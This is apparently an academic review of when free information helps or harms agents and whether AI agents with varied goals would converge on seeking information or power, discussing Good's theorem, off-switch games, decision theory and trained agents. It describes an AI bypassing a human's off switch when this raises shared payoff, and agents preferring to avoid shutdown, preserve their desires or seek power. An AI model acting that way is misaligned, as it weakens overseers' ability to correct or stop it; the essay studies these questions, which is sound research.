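News could make up for the lost insurance if it also improved production. In this example, it would have to help the winner turn the 100 into 200, since ½ × √200 is again 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* combines these effects in one economic model. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but weakens their ability to share risk through markets. When sharing risk is the better protection, even free and precise public information can be undesirable.

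Private news can leave the person who receives it better off. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 next year, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. People can trade claims that pay corn next year only if a particular harvest comes. Someone who secretly learns which harvest is coming can sell the claims that will turn out to be worthless. On average, the secret is worth as much as having 40% more corn in both years. If everyone learns it at once, prices change but nobody's consumption does, so the news is worth nothing.

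The value of Ann's information also depends on what Ben knows about it:

| Before they agree to pool | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither knows who will have the 100 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Ann knows, and Ben has no idea that she does | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Ann knows, and Ben is aware that she does | 5 | 5 |
| Both know | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, Ann keeps the 100 if she knows she will get it and pools if she knows she won't. In the third, Ben realises that Ann will agree to pool only if he will get the 100, so he refuses. Ann would now be better off not knowing. Promising to ignore what she knows doesn't help, because Ben has no reason to believe her. She would need a binding contract to pool whoever gets the 100.

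Whether early news harms agents also depends on their goals. In the same situation, the announcement would not harm Ann and Ben if they valued money in proportion to its amount, because each would expect 50 with or without the news.

Material resources can do the same harm. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben knows who will have the 100, but Ann buys a fast car and could drive off with the money instead of sharing it. If Ben knows about the car, he expects Ann to share only when she has nothing. Pooling would give him 3.54 and refusing gives him 5, so he refuses, and Ann drops from 7.07 to 5. Likewise, a weapon can prompt a rival to strike first, and wealth can attract thieves. The models of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a single agent, so they leave out such reactions to any kind of resource.

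But Ann can undo the harm from the car by selling it while Ben watches. She can't do this with information, because she would still have it after the sale.

### When the other agent wants the same thing

Ann and Ben's interests conflict once they know who has the money, but information has different effects when agents share a goal. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) study a human and an AI assistant that receive the same payoff but may know different things. The AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow the action or switch the AI off. Waiting does not itself reduce their payoff.

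In an earlier version of the game, a rational human knows everything the AI does, so the AI can always wait. Garber and colleagues show that this changes if the AI has private information. In their main example, the AI has written code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

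| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best response is to let the code run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible, if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The AI then bypasses the off switch for legacy code even though it has the same payoffs as the human. When the AI waits, the human can infer that the code is modern.

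Giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In another version of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types. If the human sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to wait with both types, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type immediately and wait with the other, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI less information can also make it wait less.

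Neither change makes the pair worse off if they play their best available plan. Garber and colleagues apply a game theory result similar to Blackwell's theorem. One way of informing the two players is at least as good as another in every such game if and only if adding noise to each player's observations can turn the first into the second. Each player's noise may depend on a shared random draw, but not on what the other player has seen.

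This guarantee can fail if the human doesn't consider why the AI is waiting. To see how, suppose that the three versions and two types of code are all equally likely, with these payoffs:

| Operating system | Type C | Type D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 0 | +2 |
| Version 1.1 | −3 | +2 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | −6 |

A human who sees only the first digit of the version number allows the code on version 1, where its average payoff is +¼, and stops it on version 2. The AI switches itself off with type C and waits for the human's decision with type D, for an average payoff of 4/6. If the human sees the full version number, the average falls to 2/6. The two types average −½ on version 1.1, so the human stops the code there, even though the AI waits only with type D, which would have yielded +2. A human who understood why the AI was waiting would have allowed type D on both 1.0 and 1.1 and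 kept the average at 4/6.

A new tool could do the same harm as extra information. Suppose the human still sees only the first digit but also has a safe mode for version 1, which gives a payoff of ½ with either type of code. That is more than the +¼ from allowing the code, so the human always uses safe mode for version 1, and the average again falls to 2/6. If both players coordinate perfectly, a new tool can't lower their best joint payoff, because they can leave it unused.

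These results measure harm by the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that this payoff may leave out some things the human cares about. If it does, information that raises the payoff while making the AI wait less could leave the human worse off.

### Acts that change the odds

Good's theorem can also fail if observing or acting changes the probabilities of the hidden states. For example, testing a match by lighting it uses it up. Acquiring material resources carries the same risk, since digging for coal can flood the mine.

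Skyrms discusses a subtler case, in which an act is evidence about a state that it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking the $1,000 therefore can't change what is in the closed box.

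*Evidential decision theory* rates an act by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it would perform that act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $900,000 by this standard and taking both is worth $101,000, so the agent takes one box.

Suppose the agent can look inside before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate for people who look. Whatever the agent sees, it will take both boxes, because the $1,000 is a pure gain once the contents are known. Before looking, the agent therefore values looking at only $101,000, so it refuses. If it doesn't look, it also leaves the visible $1,000 behind, for the same reason that it refuses the free information.

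In *causal decision theory*, an agent rates an act by what it would cause. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for this theory if the information is free and is only about the state of the world. But Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*, shows that an agent following the theory can still have reason to turn down a free observation if the act of looking is itself evidence about the state.

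In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can take either a black box or a white box. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look out of the window to check for rain, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. The agent now thinks both predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which it now values at $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which it now values at only 50 cents on average. The agent therefore prefers not to look.

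The agent would also refuse a free pebble if the predictor reacted to its picking up the pebble instead, so the weather plays no part in this. An agent that could commit in advance to taking the white box would lose nothing by looking or by picking up the pebble. This matches Maher's result that, under causal decision theory, free observation is never worse than not observing if the agent can control its future choices.

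### Agents that don't maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory includes a condition called *independence*. If an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, it should also prefer a one-in-six chance of B to a one-in-six chance of A, as long as both come with the same third lottery the rest of the time. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that an agent that violates independence will refuse free information in some situation.

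Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give an example with 100 equally likely tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

They use the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that much. With *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r*(*p*) = *p*².

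If such an agent values money in proportion to its amount, the safe option is worth 1,000. The risky one is worth

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

so the agent picks the safe option. Now suppose it can find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky option pays $2,000 with probability 10/11 and is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653. The agent would switch to it. If the ticket isn't one of the first eleven, both options pay $1,000.

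Accepting the information therefore leads to the same payments as choosing the risky option at the start. The agent values these payments at 990.1, so it refuses the information and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it. But an agent that maximises expected dollars values the risky option at $1,090 and has no reason to refuse.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that refusing can be rational if the possible gains don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Here the evidence misleads a holder of ticket 1, who switches to the risky option and gets nothing. Wakker, by contrast, thinks agents should always welcome free information, so he treats the refusal as an argument for independence. Either way, the claim that free information never hurts depends on how an agent handles risk as well as on its goal. London and Mohseni (2025),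 in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add that the claim can also fail for agents whose beliefs aren't precise probabilities.

Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the problem disappears if the agent can stick to a plan that it will later want to abandon. It could then accept the information and take the safe option anyway.

A material resource can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent holds the safe option and cannot avoid learning whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. Someone offers it a free voucher that lets it switch to the risky option afterwards. The agent knows that it would use the voucher if its ticket were one of the first eleven, so accepting the voucher is again worth 990.1 and refusing it is worth 1,000. The agent is worse off only when it has both the news and a way to switch.

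## Would agents with different goals seek the same information?

Agents with different goals could all want information without wanting the same information. The results so far mostly compare having a signal with not having it, so they bear on whether most goals give an agent reason to seek information of some kind. Acquiring a particular body of knowledge is a convergent goal only if most goals give an agent reason to seek that same knowledge, which is a stronger claim.

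Suppose a room contains two safes, A and B. Each lock has two settings that are equally likely to be right, and the two locks are independent. An agent gets one try at each safe. Note A gives the right setting for safe A, and note B gives the right setting for safe B. Half of all agents care only about opening A, and the other half only about opening B. Opening the safe it cares about is worth 1 to an agent.

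| Agent | No note | Note A | Note B | Both notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants A open | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Wants B open | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Each agent gains ½ from one of the two notes, A or B, and nothing from the other. Neither note is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem each is more useful than the other for some goal. If each agent can have only one note, half take A and half take B.

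The even split also holds when agents care about both safes. There are four possible outcomes: both safes open, only A opens, only B opens, or neither opens. Swapping "only A" with "only B" turns everything an agent can bring about with note A into everything it can bring about with note B. So in every orbit, exactly as many goals strictly favour note A as strictly favour note B.

Suppose there are a thousand safes and each agent wants to open one of them. Each agent would value the note about its own safe at almost ½, but only one agent in a thousand would value any given note at all. Someone who didn't know an agent's goal could predict that it would look for information, but not which information.

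### Choices that convergence can't settle

In the safes example, goals disagree because they concern different things. Tarsney shows that goals can also disagree because they spread utility differently over the same outcomes. His proposition 5 implies that no convergent goal ranks every pair of situations an agent might face. That is, no complete ranking guarantees both that a random agent is at least as likely to choose one situation over another when it ranks at least as high, and that the agent is strictly more likely to choose it when it ranks strictly higher.

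Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two situations with the same *n* outcomes. In one, the agent can remove an outcome and face equal chances of the rest. In the other, it can boost an outcome's probability to 3/(*n* + 2), leaving each of the others with 1/(*n* + 2). An "easy to please" agent, which values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, has an expected value of 1 if it removes the bad outcome and (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if it boosts a good one. A "hard to please" agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, has an expected value of 1/(*n* − 1) if it removes a bad outcome and 3/(*n* + 2) if it boosts the good one.

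Tarsney's conditions on random goals allow populations made up almost entirely of either type. A complete ranking that puts either situation first therefore fails for one of these populations, which will mostly choose the other situation. Ranking the two situations as equal also fails, because it would predict an even split in every population.

The same conflict can arise between two signals. Suppose a drinks machine has four unlabelled buttons, for tea, coffee, cocoa and soup. The agent names a drink and can consult one of two devices before it presses a button:

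- A *warning light* marks one of the three buttons that don't dispense the named drink, chosen at random.
- A *pointer* marks the right button half the time and each of the wrong ones one time in six.

| Agent | No signal | Warning light | Pointer | Complete chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: one drink is worth 0, the others 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one drink is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

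These agents gain from either device, but they disagree about which is better. Permuting the drinks doesn't change which device an agent prefers, because the agent can ask about any drink. Goals in the same orbit therefore lead to the same preference, which is for the warning light in some orbits and the pointer in others. In general, an agent prefers the warning light if its two middling drinks are worth more in total than its best and worst drinks. With independent uniform utilities, exactly half of random agents prefer the warning light.

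A numerical measure of power doesn't resolve the conflict. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest probability an agent can give to each set of outcomes, then averages over all the sets. In the drinks example, both devices score 31/48, yet easy-to-please agents would all choose the warning light.

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents' behavior when they have a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an expected-utility maximizer. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. He expects convergence to predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can come close to absolute power and seeking it is risky.

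The complete chart gives the agent absolute power over its drink, so no agent prefers the warning light or the pointer. If the chart is occasionally wrong, hard-to-please agents still prefer it to the other two, but an easy-to-please agent is slightly better off with the warning light, because the light always lets it avoid its bad drink. Tarsney similarly makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power.

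By the same reasoning, agents with different goals are most likely to seek the same information when it would give them control over nearly everything they might care about. Most single facts are more like note A, which helps with only some plans.

### Random desires and leaving things to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes stronger assumptions about random goals and still finds only three biases. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world might be. He assumes that these numbers are independent of one another and that each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. For one result, he also assumes that they are normally distributed with the same spread.

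Independence is a strong assumption, since an agent that wants 1,000 paperclips will probably value 1,001 almost as much. But it lets Gallow prove that, between any two options in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some can still be more likely than others to be her favourite. He derives these biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** In a single decision, Sia is more likely to choose an option if its consequences are more certain.
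- **Keeping more choices.** Suppose a new prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. She will probably pass up the first, because it is unlikely to be her favourite. With ten prizes and identically distributed desires, she passes it up nine times in ten.
- **Preserving desires.** In many simple cases, Sia is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because her changed self might choose something she doesn't want now.

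Gallow measures how little an option leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and about 0.58 for three equally likely outcomes. The higher this number, the more the option's expected utility varies from one random goal to another, so the option is more often either the best or the worst one available.

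Whether this bias covers information depends on the case and on how finely the model describes worlds. If a world records only the agent's choices and what it gets, three earlier examples give three different answers:

| Example | A plan without the information | A plan that uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three unlabelled drinks buttons and a chart | 0.58 | 1 |
| Two buttons, two possible wirings and a diagram | 0.71 | 0.71 |
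| An irreversible project and news of how it would turn out | 1 (never build) | 0.71 (build only if it will pay) |

The chart leaves less to chance, the diagram makes no difference, and using the news leaves more to chance than never building. If each world also includes the hidden state, such as the arrangement of the buttons, the difference disappears in all three examples, because looking changes what the agent does in each hidden state but not how likely each state is.

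The bias towards keeping more choices explains why about 59% of random agents read the diagram in the wiring example. Reading it gives an agent four plans instead of two, although the plans are no more certain. But this bias doesn't make agents agree on which information to seek. In the safes example, an agent has the same number of plans whichever note it reads, and those plans leave the same amount to chance.

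Gallow himself finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, and thinks his three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

### When broad gathering would follow

An agent could still collect a wide range of information, including facts it has no present use for, under any of three conditions.

**Collection is nearly free.** Suppose both safe notes are in one folder, which costs 0.1 to open. Every agent opens it because the note for its own safe is worth ½. Each therefore learns both settings, although none would have paid for the other safe's note separately. Agents also gather the same information when copying a whole database costs less than finding the one entry each needs.

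**The agent doesn't know which decisions it will face.** Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, considers an agent that thinks there is a 30% chance of rain but doesn't yet know whether it will be deciding about an umbrella, a drive or a bet. It can value the accuracy of its belief by averaging over the decisions the belief might guide. Using a theorem by Schervish, Levinstein shows that this average takes the form of a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty for inaccuracy that an agent never expects to reduce by replacing its own probability with another. The agent therefore has a reason to use resources to get information before it has any particular use for it.

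For example, suppose an agent will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If it knows the ticket will cost 60 cents, a forecast that moves its probability of rain from 0.5 to either 0.45 or 0.55 is worthless, because it won't buy the ticket either way. If the price could be anything from 0 to $1, with equal likelihood, an agent with probability *p* expects to gain

∫ (*p* − *t*) d*t* = *p*²/2

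where the integral runs over prices *t* from 0 to *p*. This function is strictly convex, so every forecast that changes *p* has some value. The weak forecast is now worth an eighth of a cent.

If only one of several possible tasks will come up, each fact becomes less valuable as the number of possible tasks grows. An agent that will have to open one of the two safes, but doesn't know which, values each note at ¼. With ten safes, each note is worth 1/20. If the agent must open all ten and the rewards add up, each note is again worth ½, in line with De Lara's theorem about added tasks.

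Research on learning algorithms gives a more general price for this kind of preparation. Jin (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a setting in which an agent first explores an unfamiliar environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to plan for it using what it has already learned. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, compare how many episodes of exploration an agent needs for different sets of possible rewards, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

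| Rewards the agent prepares for | Episodes needed for high accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One known reward function, or a limited class of them | *H*³*SA*/ε² |
| Any reward function | *H*³*S*²*A*/ε² |

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode, and ε how far the agent's eventual plan may fall short of the best one. The difference is a factor of *S*, so in an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for everything takes roughly 1,000 times as many episodes. Ridel and Cohen prove that when transition probabilities may change from step to step, no algorithm can avoid this extra factor in the worst case.

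The extra factor arises because planning for one reward function requires knowing only how good the next state will be on average, while planning for every possible reward function requires knowing the probability of each possible next state. An agent with a limited list of possible future tasks can prepare for all of them with little more data than it would need for one. Preparing for every possible reward function takes far more data, which an agent with a single known goal has no reason to collect.

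Suppose four corridors lead to the room with the safes, and guards in three of them stop anyone who enters. The agent has one attempt. A third note shows which corridor is clear, and that fact is relevant to most plans.

| Notes the agent has | Chance of opening the safe it wants |
| --- | --- |
| None, or only the other safe's note | 1/8 |
| Its own safe's note | 1/4 |
| The corridor note | 1/2 |
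| The corridor note and its own safe's note | 1 |

Every agent now prefers the corridor note to either safe's note. Knowing who can intervene is valuable for both goals because both plans pass the same guards. That knowledge would be worthless if all four corridors had guards.

Knowledge of how the environment works may be useful even more widely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent capable of achieving many multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. They consider sequences of up to *n* subgoals and an agent whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

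√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For δ = 0.1, *n* = 100 and *P* = ½, the error is at most about 0.075.

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. For example, the agent can start with one action and succeed if a given transition happens at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or start with another action and succeed if it happens more than *k* times. Its first action indicates which result is more likely, and varying *k* shows roughly how often the transition happens. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered more accurate models from agents that could achieve longer sequences of goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

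Their theorem is about a single agent that is competent at many goals, not many agents with one goal each. They also prove that an agent optimal only for goals about its next step need not know the transition probabilities at all. Even a capable agent may know little about rare transitions. The theorem shows that the agent must have certain knowledge, but not that it would give something up to acquire it.

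*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the whole state and may choose at random. In the extended proof, acting at random after the first step is an optimal way to pursue the test goals, so the agent has to reason only about which goal to attempt. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if goals also reward speed. The result also requires goals about the hidden states. If all states look the same and an agent's goals concern only what it observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. So even knowledge of how the world works isn't useful for every set of goals.

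### Facts that a task can't use

For a fixed task, a fact that can't change the best action has no value. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows how to find such facts using an influence diagram, a graph whose arrows represent how an agent's decision, its observations and other variables affect one another and the agent's utility. If a fact carries no further information about the agent's utility once the agent's decision and other observations are known, it has zero value for that decision, whatever the exact probabilities. Otherwise, it has positive value in some models with the same graph, though not necessarily in all.

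In one example, a system predicts students' university grades. It has an incentive to use a student's high school but not the student's gender, because gender does not help predict the grade in that model.

When a model has several decisions, information can be useless for one decision because other information is useless for another. For example, a scout who looks at a road only to advise a driver gains nothing by looking if the driver has no use for the advice. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) repeatedly removes links that can't carry useful information, since removing one may show that another is useless.

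These methods identify what a given task could make worth knowing. They don't show whether the same fact would matter for other tasks.

### Varying the goal

An experimenter can test whether an agent seeks a fact for a convergent reason or only for its present task by holding the environment fixed, varying the goal, and checking whether the agent still gives something up to learn the same fact. The test must require this sacrifice because an agent may otherwise take information it hardly needs.

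In the corridor example, suppose each note costs 0.1. There is also a note about the colour of the walls, which is irrelevant to both goals. Agents that maximise expected utility buy the following notes:

| Note | Agents that want A | Agents that want B | Reason for seeking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear corridor | Buy | Buy | Shared by both goals |
| Safe A's setting | Buy | Don't buy | Specific to one task |
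| Safe B's setting | Don't buy | Buy | Specific to one task |
| Wall colour | Don't buy | Don't buy | None |

If an agent buys the note about the walls, it may value knowledge for its own sake or collect it out of habit. It might then buy the corridor note for the same reason, so the experimenter couldn't treat that purchase as evidence of instrumental convergence.

The price has to be low enough for the relevant notes to be worth buying. If each note costs more than 7/16, neither type of agent buys any, because the two useful notes together raise an agent's chance of success by only 7/8. The goals also need to vary in more than their favourite outcome. If an experimenter tested only hard-to-please agents on the drinks machine, all the agents would choose the pointer, and the pointer would look convergent however many times the experimenter permuted the drinks.

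The most an agent will give up for a fact also shows how strongly it pursues that fact. Thorstad contrasts Goal Pursuit with the much stronger claim of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. If every agent in a test gives up 0.1 for the corridor note, the result supports only Goal Pursuit.

The result also depends on the environment. If safe B were outside the guarded area, agents that want B open would stop buying the corridor note, even though their goal was the same. Bostrom's definition of convergence requires usefulness across a wide range of situations as well as goals, so an experimenter would have to repeat the test in environments with different layouts and guards.

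## Do the results apply to trained AI agents?

Some of the results apply to trained agents, but none shows that most trained agents would give something up for information. The theorems about options and signals mostly concern agents that already choose actions that serve their goals well. A trained agent does what it learned to do in training, which may include looking things up unnecessarily or guessing when it should look them up.

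### Redirecting a decision procedure

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose A is a small set of outcomes and B is a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. The swapping argument then works for parameters as it did for goals, so in every orbit at least as many parameters favour B as favour A. The choice rules in theorem A.13, which depend only on expected utility, are a special case.

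The parameter doesn't have to describe a goal. Suppose a program steers Pac-Man using a number from 1 to 6. If the number is 1, Pac-Man goes left to the ghost. Otherwise, he goes right to the fruit. Five of the six numbers keep Pac-Man alive, although the program has no preferences. A program that ignores the number and always goes left is not retargetable, because all six numbers lead Pac-Man to the ghost.

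For a trained agent, the procedure is the whole training process. A researcher chooses a reward function, and training produces an agent that depends partly on chance. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting agent. Redirecting the agent means permuting the rewards and training again.

Their examples come from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. The player's first move can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose each move has a fixed reward, which a learning algorithm must estimate by trying moves. On each trial, the algorithm picks a random move with probability ε, and otherwise the move with the highest reward so far. After *T* trials, it chooses the move with the highest estimated reward. Such problems are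 called bandits, after slot machines.

Since the rewards are fixed, one try reveals a move's reward, and the algorithm can misjudge which move is best only if it has never tried that move. At ε = 0.1, it has at least a 2% chance of trying any given move on each trial. The chance that it has never tried the best move after *T* trials is therefore at most 0.98^*T*, which is 13% after 100 trials and less than 1 in 20,000 after 500. Turner and Tadepalli prove that four permutations redirect the algorithm from "down" to the other moves. In every orbit, the reward functions that make it more likely to settle on one of those moves than on "down" outnumber those that do the opposite by at least four to one.

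The random trials gather information, but ε, which sets how often they happen, is the same for every reward function. Counting reward functions therefore can't show that most of them favour random exploration.

The result also depends on whether rewards attach to moves or to final outcomes. If they attach to moves, the same four-to-one majority of reward functions would favour a move other than going down, even if going down were the only way to survive. If they attach to final outcomes, most reward functions would favour going down, because survival leads to more outcomes. The same problem arises for information. If one of the five moves were "read the map" and rewards attached to moves, most reward functions would favour not reading it, whatever it showed.

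### Getting out of the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also ask whether a trained agent would leave the first room of the temple if its reward depended on the items it holds at the end, for example 2 for a key and 5 for a sword. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to find the way out, so rewards outside the room can't affect its training. Changing the item rewards therefore makes no difference, which means DQN is not retargetable away from the first room.

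Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If its agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must have a larger reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then make the agent leave to get the sword, so this algorithm is retargetable. (An agent that could bring back both items would leave whenever both rewards were positive.) Turner and Tadepalli speculate that stronger training methods are generally more retargetable, and that good enough ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

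In this example, exploration during training makes power-seeking possible, but the trained agent doesn't have exploration as a goal. Once it has learned the way to the sword, it can go straight there without finding out anything new.

Whether a trained agent seeks information also depends on how it explores during training. In the earlier example of a machine with a wiring diagram, reading the diagram earns no reward by itself. Training can reinforce reading it only if the agent happens to read the diagram and then press the right button often enough. If that doesn't happen, no permutation of the rewards will produce an agent that reads the diagram. To apply the retargetability theorem to information, a researcher would first have to show that permuting the rewards can make agents seek information when they otherwise wouldn't.

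### What a capable agent has to know

Other theorems show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. Richens and colleagues proved one such theorem, and Cifuentes extended it to partial observability.

Cifuentes assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal up to a given length, the agent's chance of success must also be more than half of the best possible. At exactly half, the agent could choose at random between two ways of meeting a goal, and an observer would learn nothing from its choice about which was more likely to work. If the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance, an observer can estimate a transition probability of ½ to within about 0.08, using goals that involve 100 attempts at that transition.

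Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, over a collection of bets. In each bet, the agent has already taken some actions and made some observations. It then has to predict whether a certain event will follow a given sequence of further actions. Let *p* be the event's true probability, *m* the distance of *p* from ½, and *w* the probability that the agent backs the less likely side. Its *regret* is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses:

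regret = *w* · 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

Suppose *p* = 0.8 and the agent bets on the less likely outcome 20% of the time. It wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its bets instead of 80%, so its regret is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.80 = 0.15. An agent with low average regret can't often be wrong about events whose odds are far from even, so it must have some way of predicting them.

Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs memory. When the corridor robot reaches the junction after reading the map, the junction looks the same whichever side the prize is on. If the robot has forgotten the map, it has to make the same bet in both cases, so it wins only half the time. A robot that remembers the map always wins. So if such bets make up enough of the collection, a robot can achieve low regret only if its memory distinguishes the two maps.

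These bets show whether the agent thinks an event is more or less than 50% likely, but not by how much, because it makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If a competent agent prefers betting on the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, the event's probability is probably between 70% and 80%.

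In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume instead that the environment resets after each episode, so an observer can recreate the same history and test the agent repeatedly. They show that any agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations, and that recreating the history approximately rather than exactly adds only a small error.

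All these theorems describe only knowledge that a competent agent already has and that its tasks depend on. As Nayebi points out, no such theorem can prove that an agent distinguishes between situations if its goals never depend on the difference. The theorems also don't show that the agent will look for more knowledge. In Nayebi's bets, the agent only reports a prediction, and the environment then carries out the prescribed actions, so the agent never chooses whether to look at anything.

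A world model makes deliberate searching possible. A robot with an accurate model of the corridor can predict that the map will show where the prize is. Whether it goes to the map still depends on how much it values the prize and how far it has to walk.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

In 2024, Thorstad raised five objections to theorems about power-seeking. The 2026 paper develops two of these and adds another. Both papers are about power, but the objections matter for information too.

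Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, which means proving one claim and relying on another. They prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, then conjecture that agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others. An argument about information could have the same flaw. In the drinks example, every agent that isn't indifferent between the drinks gains by reading the chart on the wall, but it doesn't follow that these agents would break into the manufacturer's office if the chart were there.

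The objection new in 2026, mentioned earlier, is that an agent doesn't act on permuted versions of its goals. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber, but this doesn't mean that the helper could easily have become one. Adding more possible crimes increases the number of criminal permutations without making the helper much more likely to commit any of them. Similarly, an AI research assistant that reads medical journals and leaves patients' mail alone has permuted versions that prefer the mail, but counting those versions doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

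This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast. Turner and Tadepalli partly address it by treating the permuted parameters as inputs to a real training process, but they don't estimate how likely designers are to choose each input. Thorstad calls this gap *designer neutrality* because the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, who will use some judgment. For information, designers decide which sources an agent can open, how many searches it gets and what training rewards it for finding.

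Thorstad also argues that the models describe agents with great ability but very simple minds. An agent able to disempower humanity would probably understand why doing so is wrong, and would need a remarkable lack of moral motivation to do it anyway. Likewise, an agent able to break into a mail server could presumably understand why people want their mail to be private. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but weak evidence about how a language model will act as an agent in the middle of a long task.

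Another of Thorstad's tests is whether a simple technical fix would remove a threat. When an agent seeks information, the obvious fix is often to give it the answer. If its instructions include the setting of safe A, the agent gains nothing by looking for note A, whatever its goal. However, designers can share only what they know, and they have good reason to keep some facts from the agent, such as the answers to a test.

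### Rewards are not goals

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his blog post that extended the theorems beyond full observability. He still thought the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

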